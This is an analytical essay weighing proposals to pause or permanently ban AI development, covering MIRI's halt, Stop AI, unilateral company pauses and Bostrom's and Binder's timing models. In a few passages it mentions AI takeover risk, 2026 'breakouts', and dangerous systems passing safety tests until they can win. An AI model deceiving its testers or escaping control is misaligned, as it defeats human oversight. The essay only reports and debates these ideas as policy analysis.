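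Stop AI says its proposed limit on total computation would leave room for some specialised tools, but it would ban AlphaFold and practically every other useful neural network. The number may be a mistake, because the proposal compares it with the 80 teraFLOPS of IBM's Watson computer, which is a rate per second, not a total. Campaigners could easily correct the figure, but they would then have to say how much narrow AI to allow. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to train general models, so a higher limit could eventually permit those too.

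Stop AI also wants a federal agency to oversee AI, whose staff would all have to believe that the control problem is impossible to solve. Such an agency would probably not weaken the ban under pressure from companies, but it would also be slow to recognise a solution if somebody found one.

MIRI, by contrast, would regard never building superintelligence as a tragedy. Yudkowsky once said that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances if it had 200 years to work on alignment and no penalty for failing. MIRI and Stop AI could campaign together for decades to halt AI development, then oppose each other if somebody announced a credible solution to alignment.

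In 2024, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum described what might follow if people never built AI smarter than themselves. For more than 10,000 years, people would remain the most intelligent beings on Earth, and they would still age and die within about a century, living little longer than modern medicine allows. The writer asked why people couldn't accept this in exchange for safety. Many would find such a life perfectly good, since it is the one they have now. After discussing the idea with others, however, the writer stopped believing that anyone could stop technology from advancing for so long.

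### What enforcement would take

Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argued in 2023 that an indefinite ban would probably need a world government and perhaps a global police state. He noted that countries can't even get rid of tax havens, because each gains by undercutting the others, and that a country that developed advanced AI alone might gain far more.

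His main reason is that computing gets cheaper. He thought 10²⁴ FLOP, which then cost around $1 million, might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. The price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945, and in computer vision, better algorithms had halved the computation needed about every nine months. If both trends continued under a ban, the cost would fall to about $1,000 within six years. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers and the researchers who exchange ideas about algorithms.

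Barnett illustrated what such policing might involve with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "freedom tag", a collar worn by everyone, with cameras and microphones that send recordings to monitoring stations. Barnett worried that the damage would outlast the ban, since Germans in the formerly communist east still vote differently from those in the west more than three decades after reunification.

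At the event where Hendrycks called for a pause, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that enforcing one would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". That looks wrong for the first years of a ban, when inspectors would be watching large data centres and a few chip factories, not people's homes. His claim becomes more plausible the longer a ban lasts, unless governments also hold back progress in chips and algorithms, as MIRI proposes. A halt of 20 or 30 years might never need such surveillance, but a ban lasting centuries might, so the objection applies much more strongly to Stop AI's proposal than to MIRI's.

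One commenter told Barnett that people and states would abandon a pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Barnett replied that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, so such rule is not far-fetched. The commenter's answer also implies that a ban intended to be permanent would end if enforcing it required totalitarian rule.

Barnett granted that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the arguments for expecting a catastrophe had little to do with how real AI systems behaved. The breakouts of 2026 make that view harder to defend, but they fall well short of showing that control is impossible.

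In one respect, a permanent ban would concentrate less power than a temporary one. The policy analyst Dean Ball asked how anyone could show that a superintelligence is safe without first building it. The Marketing AI Institute reports that he feared a ban that could be lifted once safety was shown would lead governments to set up an official project to build a superintelligence, which would give them sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. Governments that never meant to build one would not need such a project. Carlsmith also thinks it is easier to design an institution that only halts progress than one that researches safety and approves further steps.

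### Whether anyone would start again

Other critics worry that a ban would succeed in permanently preventing superintelligence. On 30 November 2026, a LessWrong writer reversed the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to "if no one builds it, everyone dies." wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction from building it, because humanity would remain exposed to every other danger without a superintelligence's help.

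wolajacy thinks two forces drive AI forward. One is the slow improvement of chips, and the other is the rapid growth of investment, which depends on debt prices and the mood of the markets. Investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period in which money and interest dry up. Only the improvement of chips would then be left, and restarting the rest would be difficult.

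This is hard to reconcile with Barnett's main objection. If computing becomes so cheap that only a police state could stop people from training advanced AI, restarting development won't require today's enormous investments. If those investments are essential, a ban should be fairly easy to enforce once they are gone. Losing momentum could delay AI by many years, but it gives little reason to expect that nobody will ever build it.

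Barnett described another way a pause could become permanent. In 2011 Germany suspended part of its nuclear power for three months after the accident at Fukushima, and the suspension turned into a complete phase-out. A temporary ban on above-ground nuclear tests in 1958 led to a treaty in 1963 that is still in force. Other moratoriums ended quickly, such as the one biologists imposed on some genetic engineering in 1974. Barnett suspected that a pause on AI would last, as Germany's pause on nuclear power did, because nobody could prove a new system safe and people with other reasons for a ban, such as fear for their jobs, would want to keep it. If a world government enforced the ban for centuries, people might come to see a standstill in technology as natural.

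How much this matters depends on the danger from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that all other threats together have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and that a safe superintelligence would remove them. Without one, the accumulated risk would reach 10 percent after about 105 years and 90 percent after about 2,300. Someone who thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk should then not wait many centuries, while someone who puts the risk at 90 percent could wait two thousand years. Yampolskiy would never build it, because he thinks a safe one can't exist.

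Earlier that month, Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, had answered the worry about never restarting in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks there is little risk that people who stopped AI would fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as useful as its supporters believe, she argues, people won't forget about it. She also sees no reason to assume that people today are so much better able to act than later generations that they should make huge sacrifices to decide the matter themselves.

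Barnett's examples don't refute her. Germany gave up nuclear power, but other countries kept building reactors, and testing bombs above ground isn't profitable. A worldwide ban on AI would differ from Germany's because no country would be left to show the others what they were missing. Even so, people would still see from existing models what AI can do, and sick people would have a reason to ask for better ones.

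Grace argues that people are likely to restart AI development because AI is so useful. That should reassure MIRI, which wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, but it also means that the permanent ban Yampolskiy and Stop AI want is unlikely to last.

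## Whether one company should stop alone

MIRI's halt, both plans in AI 2040 and the permanent bans all need governments to act. In the autumn of 2026, people worried about AI began arguing about what a single company should do if governments don't. The argument started on 31 October, when Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticised a strategy he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. As he describes it, its supporters make three demands:

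- A safety-minded AI company must stop, even if it expects its rivals to carry on.
- Safety-minded employees should quit, whatever team they are on and even if they think their company is better than its competitors.
- A safety-minded country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries keep racing.

Alexander would prefer a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. He calls this Plan A, and uses the label for both the managed slowdown and the full shutdown in AI 2040. If nobody can arrange a global pause, his fallback is Plan C, in which the safety-minded companies at the front pause together for as long as their lead over the nearest rival that doesn't share their worries. That lead might be six months for one company, or two months for two companies together. They would wait until the last moment to pause, so that they could use AIs on the brink of superintelligence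 for alignment research. They would then release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned, just before the rival overtook them. Alexander calls this plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world that can't get a global pause in time.

Alexander writes that until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for something like the fallback. ChatGPT then alarmed the public and made a pause look more achievable. He thinks it was right to put more effort into a pause after that, but he also thinks many people now treat the fallback as discredited and would damage the fallback's chances for little or no gain.

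### What months of research can achieve

The fallback has value only if a few months of alignment research would make the careful company's superintelligence less likely to kill everyone than its rival's. If it would, stopping early is a serious loss, because a less careful rival then builds superintelligence first. A company loses little by giving up its lead if the research would achieve nothing, since it then hardly matters who builds superintelligence first. In 2021 Yudkowsky rejected much the same plan because he expected the research to fail in the time available.

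A public stop might also make a global pause more likely, since a company that gives up revenue shows more conviction than one that signs a statement. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a global pause is 10 percent, and that humanity would survive with 80 percent probability if it got one. The table shows how much a public stop would have to raise the chance of a global pause to be worth the lost lead:

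| What months of research achieve | Survival if the company uses its lead | Survival if it has given up its lead | Necessary rise in the chance of a global pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 40% | 20% | 30 points |
| Unsure, with even odds on the other two rows | 21% | 10.5% | 14 points |
| Almost nothing | 2% | 1% | 1 point |

Stopping alone makes sense only if it raises the chance of a global pause by at least (1 − p)(c − d) / (s − d), where p is the current chance of a global pause, s is the chance of survival with one, and c and d are the chances of survival in the two middle columns. Someone in the top row should oppose the stop unless it would raise the chance of a global pause from 10 to 40 percent. Someone in the bottom row could support it even if it probably wouldn't lead to a global pause. They want a global pause equally and disagree only about how likely alignment research is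 to succeed.

Zvi Mowshowitz's view in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) is closest to the middle row. He thinks alignment under the fallback might be either nearly hopeless or difficult but very achievable, and that building superintelligence might end badly even if alignment is solved. Because of this uncertainty, he accepts what he considers Alexander's best point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of humanity's chance lies in the fallback.

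Mowshowitz disagrees about what follows for any one person or group. The table compares a company that stops completely with one that doesn't, but a single resignation or campaign changes much less, and he thinks it could help or harm the fallback. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even the fallback, though extreme ones might harm it. For example, an employee who warns the public might make a treaty more likely and also make the companies more careful if no treaty comes.

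The size of the lead also matters. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is following a version of the fallback in which it races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, uses its lead for alignment research, then gambles on one decisive act. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, even people hopeful about research have little to lose from an early stop, unless several companies pause together and so have a longer lead over the next one. CA23 also lists points in favour of the strategy, including that commercial success gives a company influence over policy. A company that stopped would probably lose some of that influence at a time when it wanted governments to listen.

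In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Nicholas Decker (2026) argues that a lead also helps with safety before the final months, because a company that is ahead can monitor its models more closely, or delay when something looks risky, without falling behind. He thinks that if the leaders paused now, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, and expects a pause now to look as silly in hindsight as OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019.

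That advice only works if there is time to wait. Nikola Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests that without a slowdown the median arrival date for superintelligence might be early 2028, and Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within a year. On those forecasts, a company that saved its pause for later might never use it. People who expect nothing from alignment research have another reason to ignore Decker's advice, because they don't think the saved months would be more useful later.

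### Irving's conditional pause

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small experiments on capability, but resumes if others don't follow. During the pause, its staff work on alignment and products. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition for everyone, then works with other companies and governments to improve it.

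Irving doesn't think it would be easier to get companies to promise that they will stop if their rivals do, even though such a promise requires nothing of them at first. A company that had made this promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, and he doesn't think companies tend to do that.

A company can limit how much of its lead it loses by making its pause conditional. Suppose it is six months ahead, pauses for two months, and restarts because nobody has followed. If its rivals kept going at the same pace, it is still four months ahead. It has also gained two months of alignment research, though with weaker models than Alexander wants to use. The important question for him is how much more the researchers could have learned in those two months on the brink of superintelligence. A pessimist would care mainly about whether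 anyone else was likely to follow.

Irving's condition also avoids one of Decker's objections. Decker argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause that lasts until then is permanent. He would settle for "solved enough", just as people manage to communicate without ever being able to prove that they understand each other's words. A company following Irving's condition would restart if its rivals kept going, even without proof that alignment was solved or solved enough. The objection applies much more to MIRI's halt, though the comparison with language is weak there, because people can clear up a misunderstanding but might not survive a mistake about superintelligence.

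A pessimist might object to moving staff into alignment. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Yair Halberstadt, 2026) describes the dispute over this work. Critics say that current methods are unlikely to work on superintelligence, but that companies need them to release models, so the research speeds up the companies without making anyone safer. It may also prevent the frightening failures that could persuade people to pause. Supporters answer that the research might help with superintelligence, and should at least make it safe to use AI a generation or two more advanced, which could then help with alignment. If the critics are right, Irving's pause helps by stopping the training runs, and the extra alignment work might undo some of that benefit.

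### Whether the fallback is just another way of racing

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, compares Alexander's fallback with an American technology entrepreneur's aggressive post about AI. Alexander sounds much more thoughtful, but Buterin argues that both plans rest on the same reasoning: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do.

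He bases his criticism on Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, from which he learned to treat others in ways that would improve the world if everybody did the same. Alexander preferred honest debate to violence because being right gives people an advantage in debate but not in violence. Racing also fails this test, because if every company believes it is the careful one, they all race and nobody gets much of a lead.

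The fallback does differ from ordinary racing in its last months, if the companies really stop. They would have to give up their lead when it was most valuable to them, after years of doing everything they could to extend it. Alexander accepts that they might not manage to pause together. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Ben Pace, 2026) quotes his reply that failing to get a mutual pause is no reason to demand that the better side surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to give up or good people to desert its army, and he wouldn't want a country to scrap all its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

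Pace answers with a story in which Mexican drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government, so another group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest it too. In another example, one country secretly races to build enough nuclear weapons to take power by threatening human extinction. A second country races to make the same threat first, so that it can take power and then disempower its rival.

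A strong Ukrainian army doesn't threaten to kill all Ukrainians, whereas a superintelligence might kill everyone no matter who built it. Alexander's comparison therefore fits if the careful company can make its AI much safer than its rival's, and Pace's nuclear example fits if it can't. Which one fits depends again on whether alignment research can succeed. The Mexican example also raises a separate question about consent, because the second group would seize power without anyone's agreement even if it kept its word.

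### Employees and money

Halberstadt thinks the dispute about alignment work is a bad reason to refuse or leave an alignment job at a leading company. He argues that someone equally talented who cares less about extinction would take the job. He adds that people inside can influence decisions, and that a resignation attracts more attention than a refusal to apply, especially if several colleagues resign together. He advises new employees to announce in advance what would make them leave.

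A commenter replied that if the replacement is just as good, a worried researcher is free to do something more useful elsewhere, for instance at the evaluator METR. Halberstadt answered that the replacement would be equally skilled but focus on getting the current model released. The value of staying therefore depends largely on how freely a researcher can choose what to work on. Mowshowitz thinks quitting a leading company while raising the alarm obviously works.

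Seth Herd and the LessWrong user cousin_it debated how to divide money and effort between alignment research and slowing AI down. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), they say they exchanged and revised statements privately until both were ready to publish, and that by then they had convinced each other on many points. According to Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a satirical summary written by an AI, cousin_it thinks campaigns to slow AI deserve more money, and notes that Ralph Nader helped make cars safer without ever working on car technology. The summary says Herd thinks the answer depends on the project and offers a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates.

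Barlark also takes the exchange to suggest that, ideally, fewer than 5 percent of the companies' alignment staff would quit loudly, along with a larger share of their capability researchers. If all the worried people left, only optimists would remain. Herd's top priority is finding out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems, which people now mostly guess at. This is sensible because a good answer would move people from one row of the table to another, but it will be very hard to get one before such systems exist.

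### What a few months are worth to someone who wants decades

*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* claims that Yudkowsky, who is waiting for human enhancement, is the only supporter of slowing AI who can explain why it would lead to better decisions. A six-month pause won't produce enhanced researchers, and it is less than 2 percent of the thirty years that Yudkowsky once suggested alignment might take. But if it delays a catastrophe by six months, it gives about eight billion people six more months of life.

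A pause by one company could also help people prepare for a longer one. Carlsmith distinguishes progress in safety from the ability to judge risks and the ability to restrain development, and someone who has given up on the first can still work on the other two. Jurkovic wants outside experts to measure AI progress, the automation of AI research and companies' use of computing power, as a technical basis for a pause. Six months is a useful amount of time for this work. He also wants campaigners to press the companies to pause or slow down sharply within six to twelve months, without waiting for the government.

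The delay might be shorter than the pause, because companies that kept buying chips could make up some of the lost time afterwards. It might also be much longer if the AI winter that wolajacy fears set in, which anyone hoping for a delay of decades would welcome.

A pause could also set a precedent. Once one company had stopped, others would find it harder to call stopping impossible, and they would have a working definition of a pause to copy. But Belrose warned in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* that supporters can't assume a stop-gap will grow into a global pause, and have to ask whether it would be worse than nothing if it didn't. OpenAI's temporary pause in 2026 has not led to an international halt. If a company paused and then restarted because nobody had followed, its rivals could cite that as proof that stopping alone is pointless.

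A short pause might use up political will, too. If a company or government paused AI development for six months and nothing terrible happened, voters might decide that the warnings had been exaggerated, and politicians might feel they had already dealt with the problem. It would then be harder to ask for another pause. Jurkovic would lobby the federal government for a pause only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, so there may be little political will to spare. But a pause that went smoothly could also make people less afraid of a longer one. Katja Grace thinks that stopping dangerous AI too little is vastly worse than stopping it too much.

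For a pessimist, a six-month pause matters far more for how it changes the chance of a later, longer halt than for the six months themselves. If the pause made a thirty-year halt just 1.7 percentage points less likely, the average delay would be no longer than before. The pessimist also thinks that only a long halt gives anyone a chance to solve alignment, so an even smaller drop would make the short pause harmful on balance, and a small rise would make it very worthwhile.

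## Testing the position for consistency

People who want a pause ask for anything from a few months to forever, mostly because they want the time for different things:

| Proposal | What the time is for | Years it needs | What must go right | What ends the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt, with enhanced researchers | Raising people intelligent enough to solve alignment | Roughly 30 to 55 before they start work, then years or decades of research | The halt lasts, the biology works, and the researchers judge their own ideas well | The American and Chinese governments accept the researchers' design |
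| A halt for new theory | Understanding goals and agency | Unknown, perhaps ten at the least | Somebody finds the right theory, and it holds for AI that nobody has built yet | Experts trust the theory |
| MIRI's off switch | Being able to find and stop dangerous projects | Perhaps a few to build, then no limit | The United States and China cooperate and find the chips | Nothing, unless somebody solves alignment |
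| Plan A | Having expert-level AIs solve alignment | About ten | The AIs work honestly and people can contain them | Governments decide the AIs are aligned |
| Plan S | Unsettled, perhaps better politics or enhancement | 25 or more | The ban on large-scale AI research holds | Left open |
| Permanent ban | Ordinary life with narrow AI | No end | Governments stop every secret project | Nothing |
| One company stopping alone | Some research, and pressure on others to stop | Up to about half a year | Rivals or governments follow | Rivals catch up or refuse to follow |

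The off switch and the permanent ban are the only long pauses that could work without a discovery, but governments could never safely relax either one. The others would have to last long enough for researchers to make a useful discovery, and researchers would have to make one.

### Whether a pause is worthless if research is hopeless

Critics argue that if alignment research is hopeless, a pause only postpones the disaster. A simple calculation can test this. Let p be the chance of a good outcome for humanity without a pause. The chance with a pause is:

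V = s[qg + (1 − q)f] + (1 − s)b

- s is the chance that the pause lasts as long as planned.
- q is the chance that the hoped-for payoff, such as enhanced researchers or a new theory, arrives in that time.
- g is the chance of a good outcome if the payoff arrives.
- f is the chance of a good outcome if the pause lasts but the payoff doesn't arrive.
- b is the chance of a good outcome if the pause breaks.

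Suppose a pause is meant to last 25 years and has a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year. Then s is 0.97²⁵, or about 0.47. Suppose also that q is 0.4. These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrations, because nobody has measured them.

A pessimist might put p at 0.05 and expect no better if the pause breaks or produces nothing, so f and b are 0.05 too. That is roughly MIRI's view of an unsuccessful pause. In September 2025, MIRI considered a single AI project under tight international controls, with all other development banned, and still thought that by far the likeliest outcome was that everyone would die. If the pessimist thinks the payoff would raise the chance of a good outcome to 0.5, then:

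V = 0.47 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05) + 0.53 × 0.05 ≈ 0.13

The pause more than doubles the pessimist's chance of a good outcome.

An optimist might put p and f at 0.6 and g at 0.8, but fear that a broken pause would lead to a more reckless race, so that b is only 0.5. Then:

V = 0.47 × (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6) + 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 0.58

That is slightly worse than the 0.6 the optimist expects without a pause.

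On these numbers, the person who expects less from today's research has the better reason to pause. If f and b both equal p, the gain from a pause is s × q × (g − p), which is zero only if the pause can't last, the hoped-for result can't arrive, or that result wouldn't help. The critics are right about anyone who considers the current work hopeless and whose only plan is to give the same researchers more time for it. Yudkowsky was close to that position in 2021, but he now hopes for different researchers.

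The pessimist's position depends on the payoff making a big difference. If g were 0.1 instead of 0.5, V would be only 0.06. Someone who thinks alignment is far too hard for today's best researchers could reasonably suspect that it is also too hard for people one or two steps beyond them, and the calculation can't show whether that suspicion is correct.

### How much depends on the numbers

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

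| Change | Pessimist's chance with a pause (0.05 without) | Optimist's chance with a pause (0.60 without) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 1 percent yearly risk of collapse | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 50 percent risk of collapse within ten years | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 40-year pause | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Only a 10 percent chance of the payoff | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| A broken pause is no worse than no pause | 0.13 | 0.64 |
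| A broken pause halves the chance of a good outcome | 0.12 | 0.48 |

The pessimist favours the pause in every row, mainly because someone with a 5 percent chance has little to lose. Even if every broken pause ended in catastrophe, the pessimist's chance would be 11 percent, and the pause would become a bad bet only if the chance of the payoff fell below about 13 percent.

For an optimist, reducing the yearly risk that the agreement collapses from 3 percent to just under 2.3 percent would be enough to make the pause worthwhile. Optimists should therefore care more than pessimists about how well governments design the agreement.

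The formula treats a pause that breaks in its first year like one that breaks in its twenty-fourth. It assumes people can tell whether the pause has achieved its goal, though officials might approve an unsafe design by mistake. It leaves out other catastrophes during the pause and any freedom people lose to enforcement. It also compares a pause with no pause, while a campaigner has to consider how likely the campaign is to bring one about.

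People can also disagree about what counts as a good outcome. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) reports a conversation with antra, a contributor to the group Anima Labs, who opposes a pause. antra values some futures in which humans lose power but life and many kinds of mind survive. antra therefore sees the future without a pause as better than somebody who counts any loss of human control as a disaster would, even if they both expect the same events.

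antra also expects somebody to break any ban on training new AI within three or four years, which would make s for a 25-year pause practically zero. Even on an optimistic view, antra sees only an even chance of good regulation after an incident, and thinks bad regulation would permanently damage the prospects for alignment. antra says that only somebody very pessimistic, or with unusual values, would take this bet.

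The calculation supports that. Suppose good and bad regulation are equally likely, and a pessimist thinks good regulation would raise the chance of success from 5 to 50 percent while bad regulation would reduce it to zero. The average is 25 percent, so the pessimist gains by taking the bet. For an optimist whose 60 percent would become 80 or 30, the average is 55 percent, so the optimist should refuse. The post's author began the conversation in favour of a pause and came away more wary of one.

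### Published models of when to build superintelligence

Several researchers have built more detailed models of the same choice. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), D. Binder weighs the one-off risk of building superintelligence against the other dangers that accumulate while humanity waits. In the model, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it would raise the chance of building superintelligence safely by a larger proportion than that year's other dangers would lower it.

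Suppose those other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year. If the chance of building superintelligence safely is 90 percent, it has to rise by about 0.09 percentage points a year to make waiting worthwhile. If the chance is 5 percent, it has to rise by only 0.005 points. So a pessimist can justify waiting even if progress is extremely slow, but not if there is none. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent from AI.

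Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches conclusions much less favourable to a long pause, partly because he counts only people who are already alive. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that an aligned superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it at once gives people more years on average than never launching it whenever:

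(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The launch would increase the average person's life expectancy at any risk below about 97 percent. At a risk of 95 percent, the average person would expect to live another 70 years with the launch and 40 without it. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

He then lets people wait while research makes AI safer. The best wait in years is:

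t = (1/r) × ln[x(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here x is the risk today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after it. If the result is negative, people should launch at once. The next table shows how long it is best to wait, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the initial risk is 95 percent. The right-hand column discounts the future, so each year of life counts 3 percent less than the one before.

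| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait if all years count equally | Best wait with 3 percent discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 0.1% | 17 years | 784 years |
| 1% | 31 years | 93 years |
| 10% | 16 years | 17 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 5 years |

The figure of 31 years comes from the formula. The paper's own table has 14.3, apparently a misprint.

The top row partly supports the critics. If research never makes AI safer, people should either launch at once or never launch, and a temporary pause is never best. But Bostrom assumes that safety improves at a steady rate, while Yudkowsky and Soares hope for a large improvement once enhanced researchers have had time to work. The pessimist and optimist from the earlier calculation show what difference that makes. Suppose every bad outcome kills everyone, and superintelligence arrives as soon as the 25-year pause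 ends or breaks. With Bostrom's death rates and no discounting, the average person alive today can expect:

| | Launch now | Try a 25-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 70 years | About 123 years |
| Optimist | 840 years | About 540 years |

The pessimist still gains from the pause, but the optimist's small loss becomes large because many people who could otherwise have lived for centuries would die during the pause.

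Bostrom's death rate exaggerates what is lost by waiting. A rate of one person in 40 each year would mean about 200 million annual deaths in a world of eight billion, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. With a more realistic rate, the optimist would lose less by waiting and the pessimist would gain more.

Bostrom disagrees with MIRI more deeply about when research is most useful. He expects safety work to go fastest just after people have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. He would therefore move quickly towards that point, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

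In one version of Bostrom's model, researchers test the system repeatedly, and the chance that it fails each test equals the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. A system with a 95 percent risk would fail nearly every test. Yudkowsky and Soares think a dangerous system might pass, because tests can't reproduce the moment when it first becomes able to win. If they are right, waiting until the system exists would gain much less safety than Bostrom assumes.

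Bostrom doesn't recommend a policy based on these models. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people. People who also care whether humanity has a future have a reason to wait longer, since extinction would prevent every later generation from existing.

### Whether MIRI is pessimistic only about science

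Critics also say that MIRI is selectively pessimistic. Its leaders doubt that thousands of researchers can solve alignment, yet they hope that rival governments will keep an unprecedented agreement for decades while biologists produce people smarter than Einstein. People at MIRI once had similar doubts about politics. Before MIRI announced its new strategy, a commenter speaking for the organization argued that humanity had never managed anything as difficult as enforcing a 50-year ban on advanced AI, and thought that solving alignment was a lot more realistic.

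MIRI replies that its leaders also rate their own plan's chances as low. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe enhancement during a ban as the best plan they can think of that "maybe has a chance of working in real life". If there is a 10 percent chance that governments agree to the 25-year pause in the pessimist's calculation, that possibility raises the overall chance of a good outcome only from 5 percent to about 5.8 percent. Someone can support the pause on those terms without being hopeful about politics or biology.

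There is also a good reason to be more pessimistic about alignment than about human enhancement or a treaty. If a method of enhancement doesn't work, biologists can try another, and if a treaty breaks before anyone has built a superintelligence, governments can negotiate again. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second attempt at alignment. People who agree can consistently demand much stronger evidence from alignment research than from embryo selection.

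Their hope for a political halt even depends on their pessimism about alignment. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that no government would race to build superintelligence if its leaders understood that they would die too. It concedes that a reckless state might try if its leaders saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. The halt is therefore most stable if leaders are as pessimistic as MIRI. A leader who shared the optimist's numbers would prefer to break it, so Wei Dai's doubts about MIRI's confidence are a problem for enforcement as well as for MIRI's reputation.

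Dai's other objection is that institutions unable to judge alignment work can't judge Yudkowsky's warning either. A long halt would make this objection more serious too, because leaders would have to keep believing the warning for decades while well-behaved AI models became part of everyday life.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. More than eighty years after the first atomic bomb, there has been no large nuclear war, and in June 2025 the United States bombed Iran to disrupt its nuclear programme. They think another eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough". But if an agreement had a 3 percent risk of collapsing each year, it would have only about a 9 percent chance of lasting that long. For an even chance, the yearly risk would have to be below 0.9 percent.

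The precedent is also weaker than it looks. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite international law and the world survived, but it might not survive one such failure with superintelligence. antra adds that a weapon of mass destruction is of little use unless others know about it, while a government or company could benefit from AI in secret.

In *Resources for Chapter 13*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the time a halt would gain "ultimately finite". Researchers might find much more efficient ways to build AI just by studying existing language models, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to learn enough to do so long before they learn enough to align a superintelligence. So some of the alignment work their treaty would allow could shorten the halt.

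The charge of selective pessimism is most convincing on expert opinion. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares cite conversations with biotechnology researchers who see promising ways to enhance intelligence soon. They give less weight to alignment researchers' optimism. Mistakes in the two fields would do different amounts of harm, which justifies some of this difference, but it doesn't make the biologists' forecasts any more accurate. If a halt is supposed to produce enhanced researchers, q deserves as much scepticism as the chance of solving alignment.

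### Speeding up enhancement or slowing down AI

If enhanced researchers have to arrive before superintelligence, people can either speed up enhancement or slow down AI. A commenter on MIRI's strategy pointed out that the ratio of the two speeds is what matters, and asked how hard each would be to change. Speeding up enhancement looks much cheaper. Making the methods technically ready might cost up to $1 billion, while another commenter thought stopping AI could easily cost $3 trillion in lost economic value over a few years.

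Comparing these sums is misleading for somebody deciding where to donate. A donor to a campaign for a halt wouldn't pay the $3 trillion, only the cost of making the halt slightly more likely. Money also can't make children grow up faster, so if superintelligence is a few years away, enhanced children won't be old enough to help before it arrives unless there is a halt.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write on the If Anyone Builds It website that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. *FAQ*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum defending the genetic methods, concedes that they are almost totally useless if artificial general intelligence arrives within 15 years. It still argues that enhancement gets far too little money and talent.

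This explains why MIRI campaigns for a halt first, but not why people who want enhanced researchers should wait for the halt before speeding up enhancement. Suppose the plan needs a 40-year halt with a 3 percent risk of collapse each year. The halt then has about a 30 percent chance of lasting long enough. If faster progress in biology cut the time needed to 30 years, the chance would be 40 percent. To gain as much by improving the treaty, governments would have to cut the yearly risk to about 2.3 percent.

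If there is also a 10 percent chance that governments agree to a halt, saving those ten years is worth about as much as raising that chance to 13.5 percent. It isn't obvious which is easier, but far fewer people work on enhancement than on slowing AI, so an extra donation to enhancement might achieve more.

Starting early matters even more if the pause may be short, because trained biologists and working methods would be ready when it began. If the pause were certain to last a century, people could build the field after it started.

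MIRI's leaders also want more investment in enhancement. They say they aren't experts in the biology, but on their website they invite funders, researchers and policymakers to get in touch and offer to introduce them to one another. MIRI's main work is policy and communication. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI said it planned to try things unlike anything it had tried before, and suggested that donors consider the book when judging its ability to change direction.

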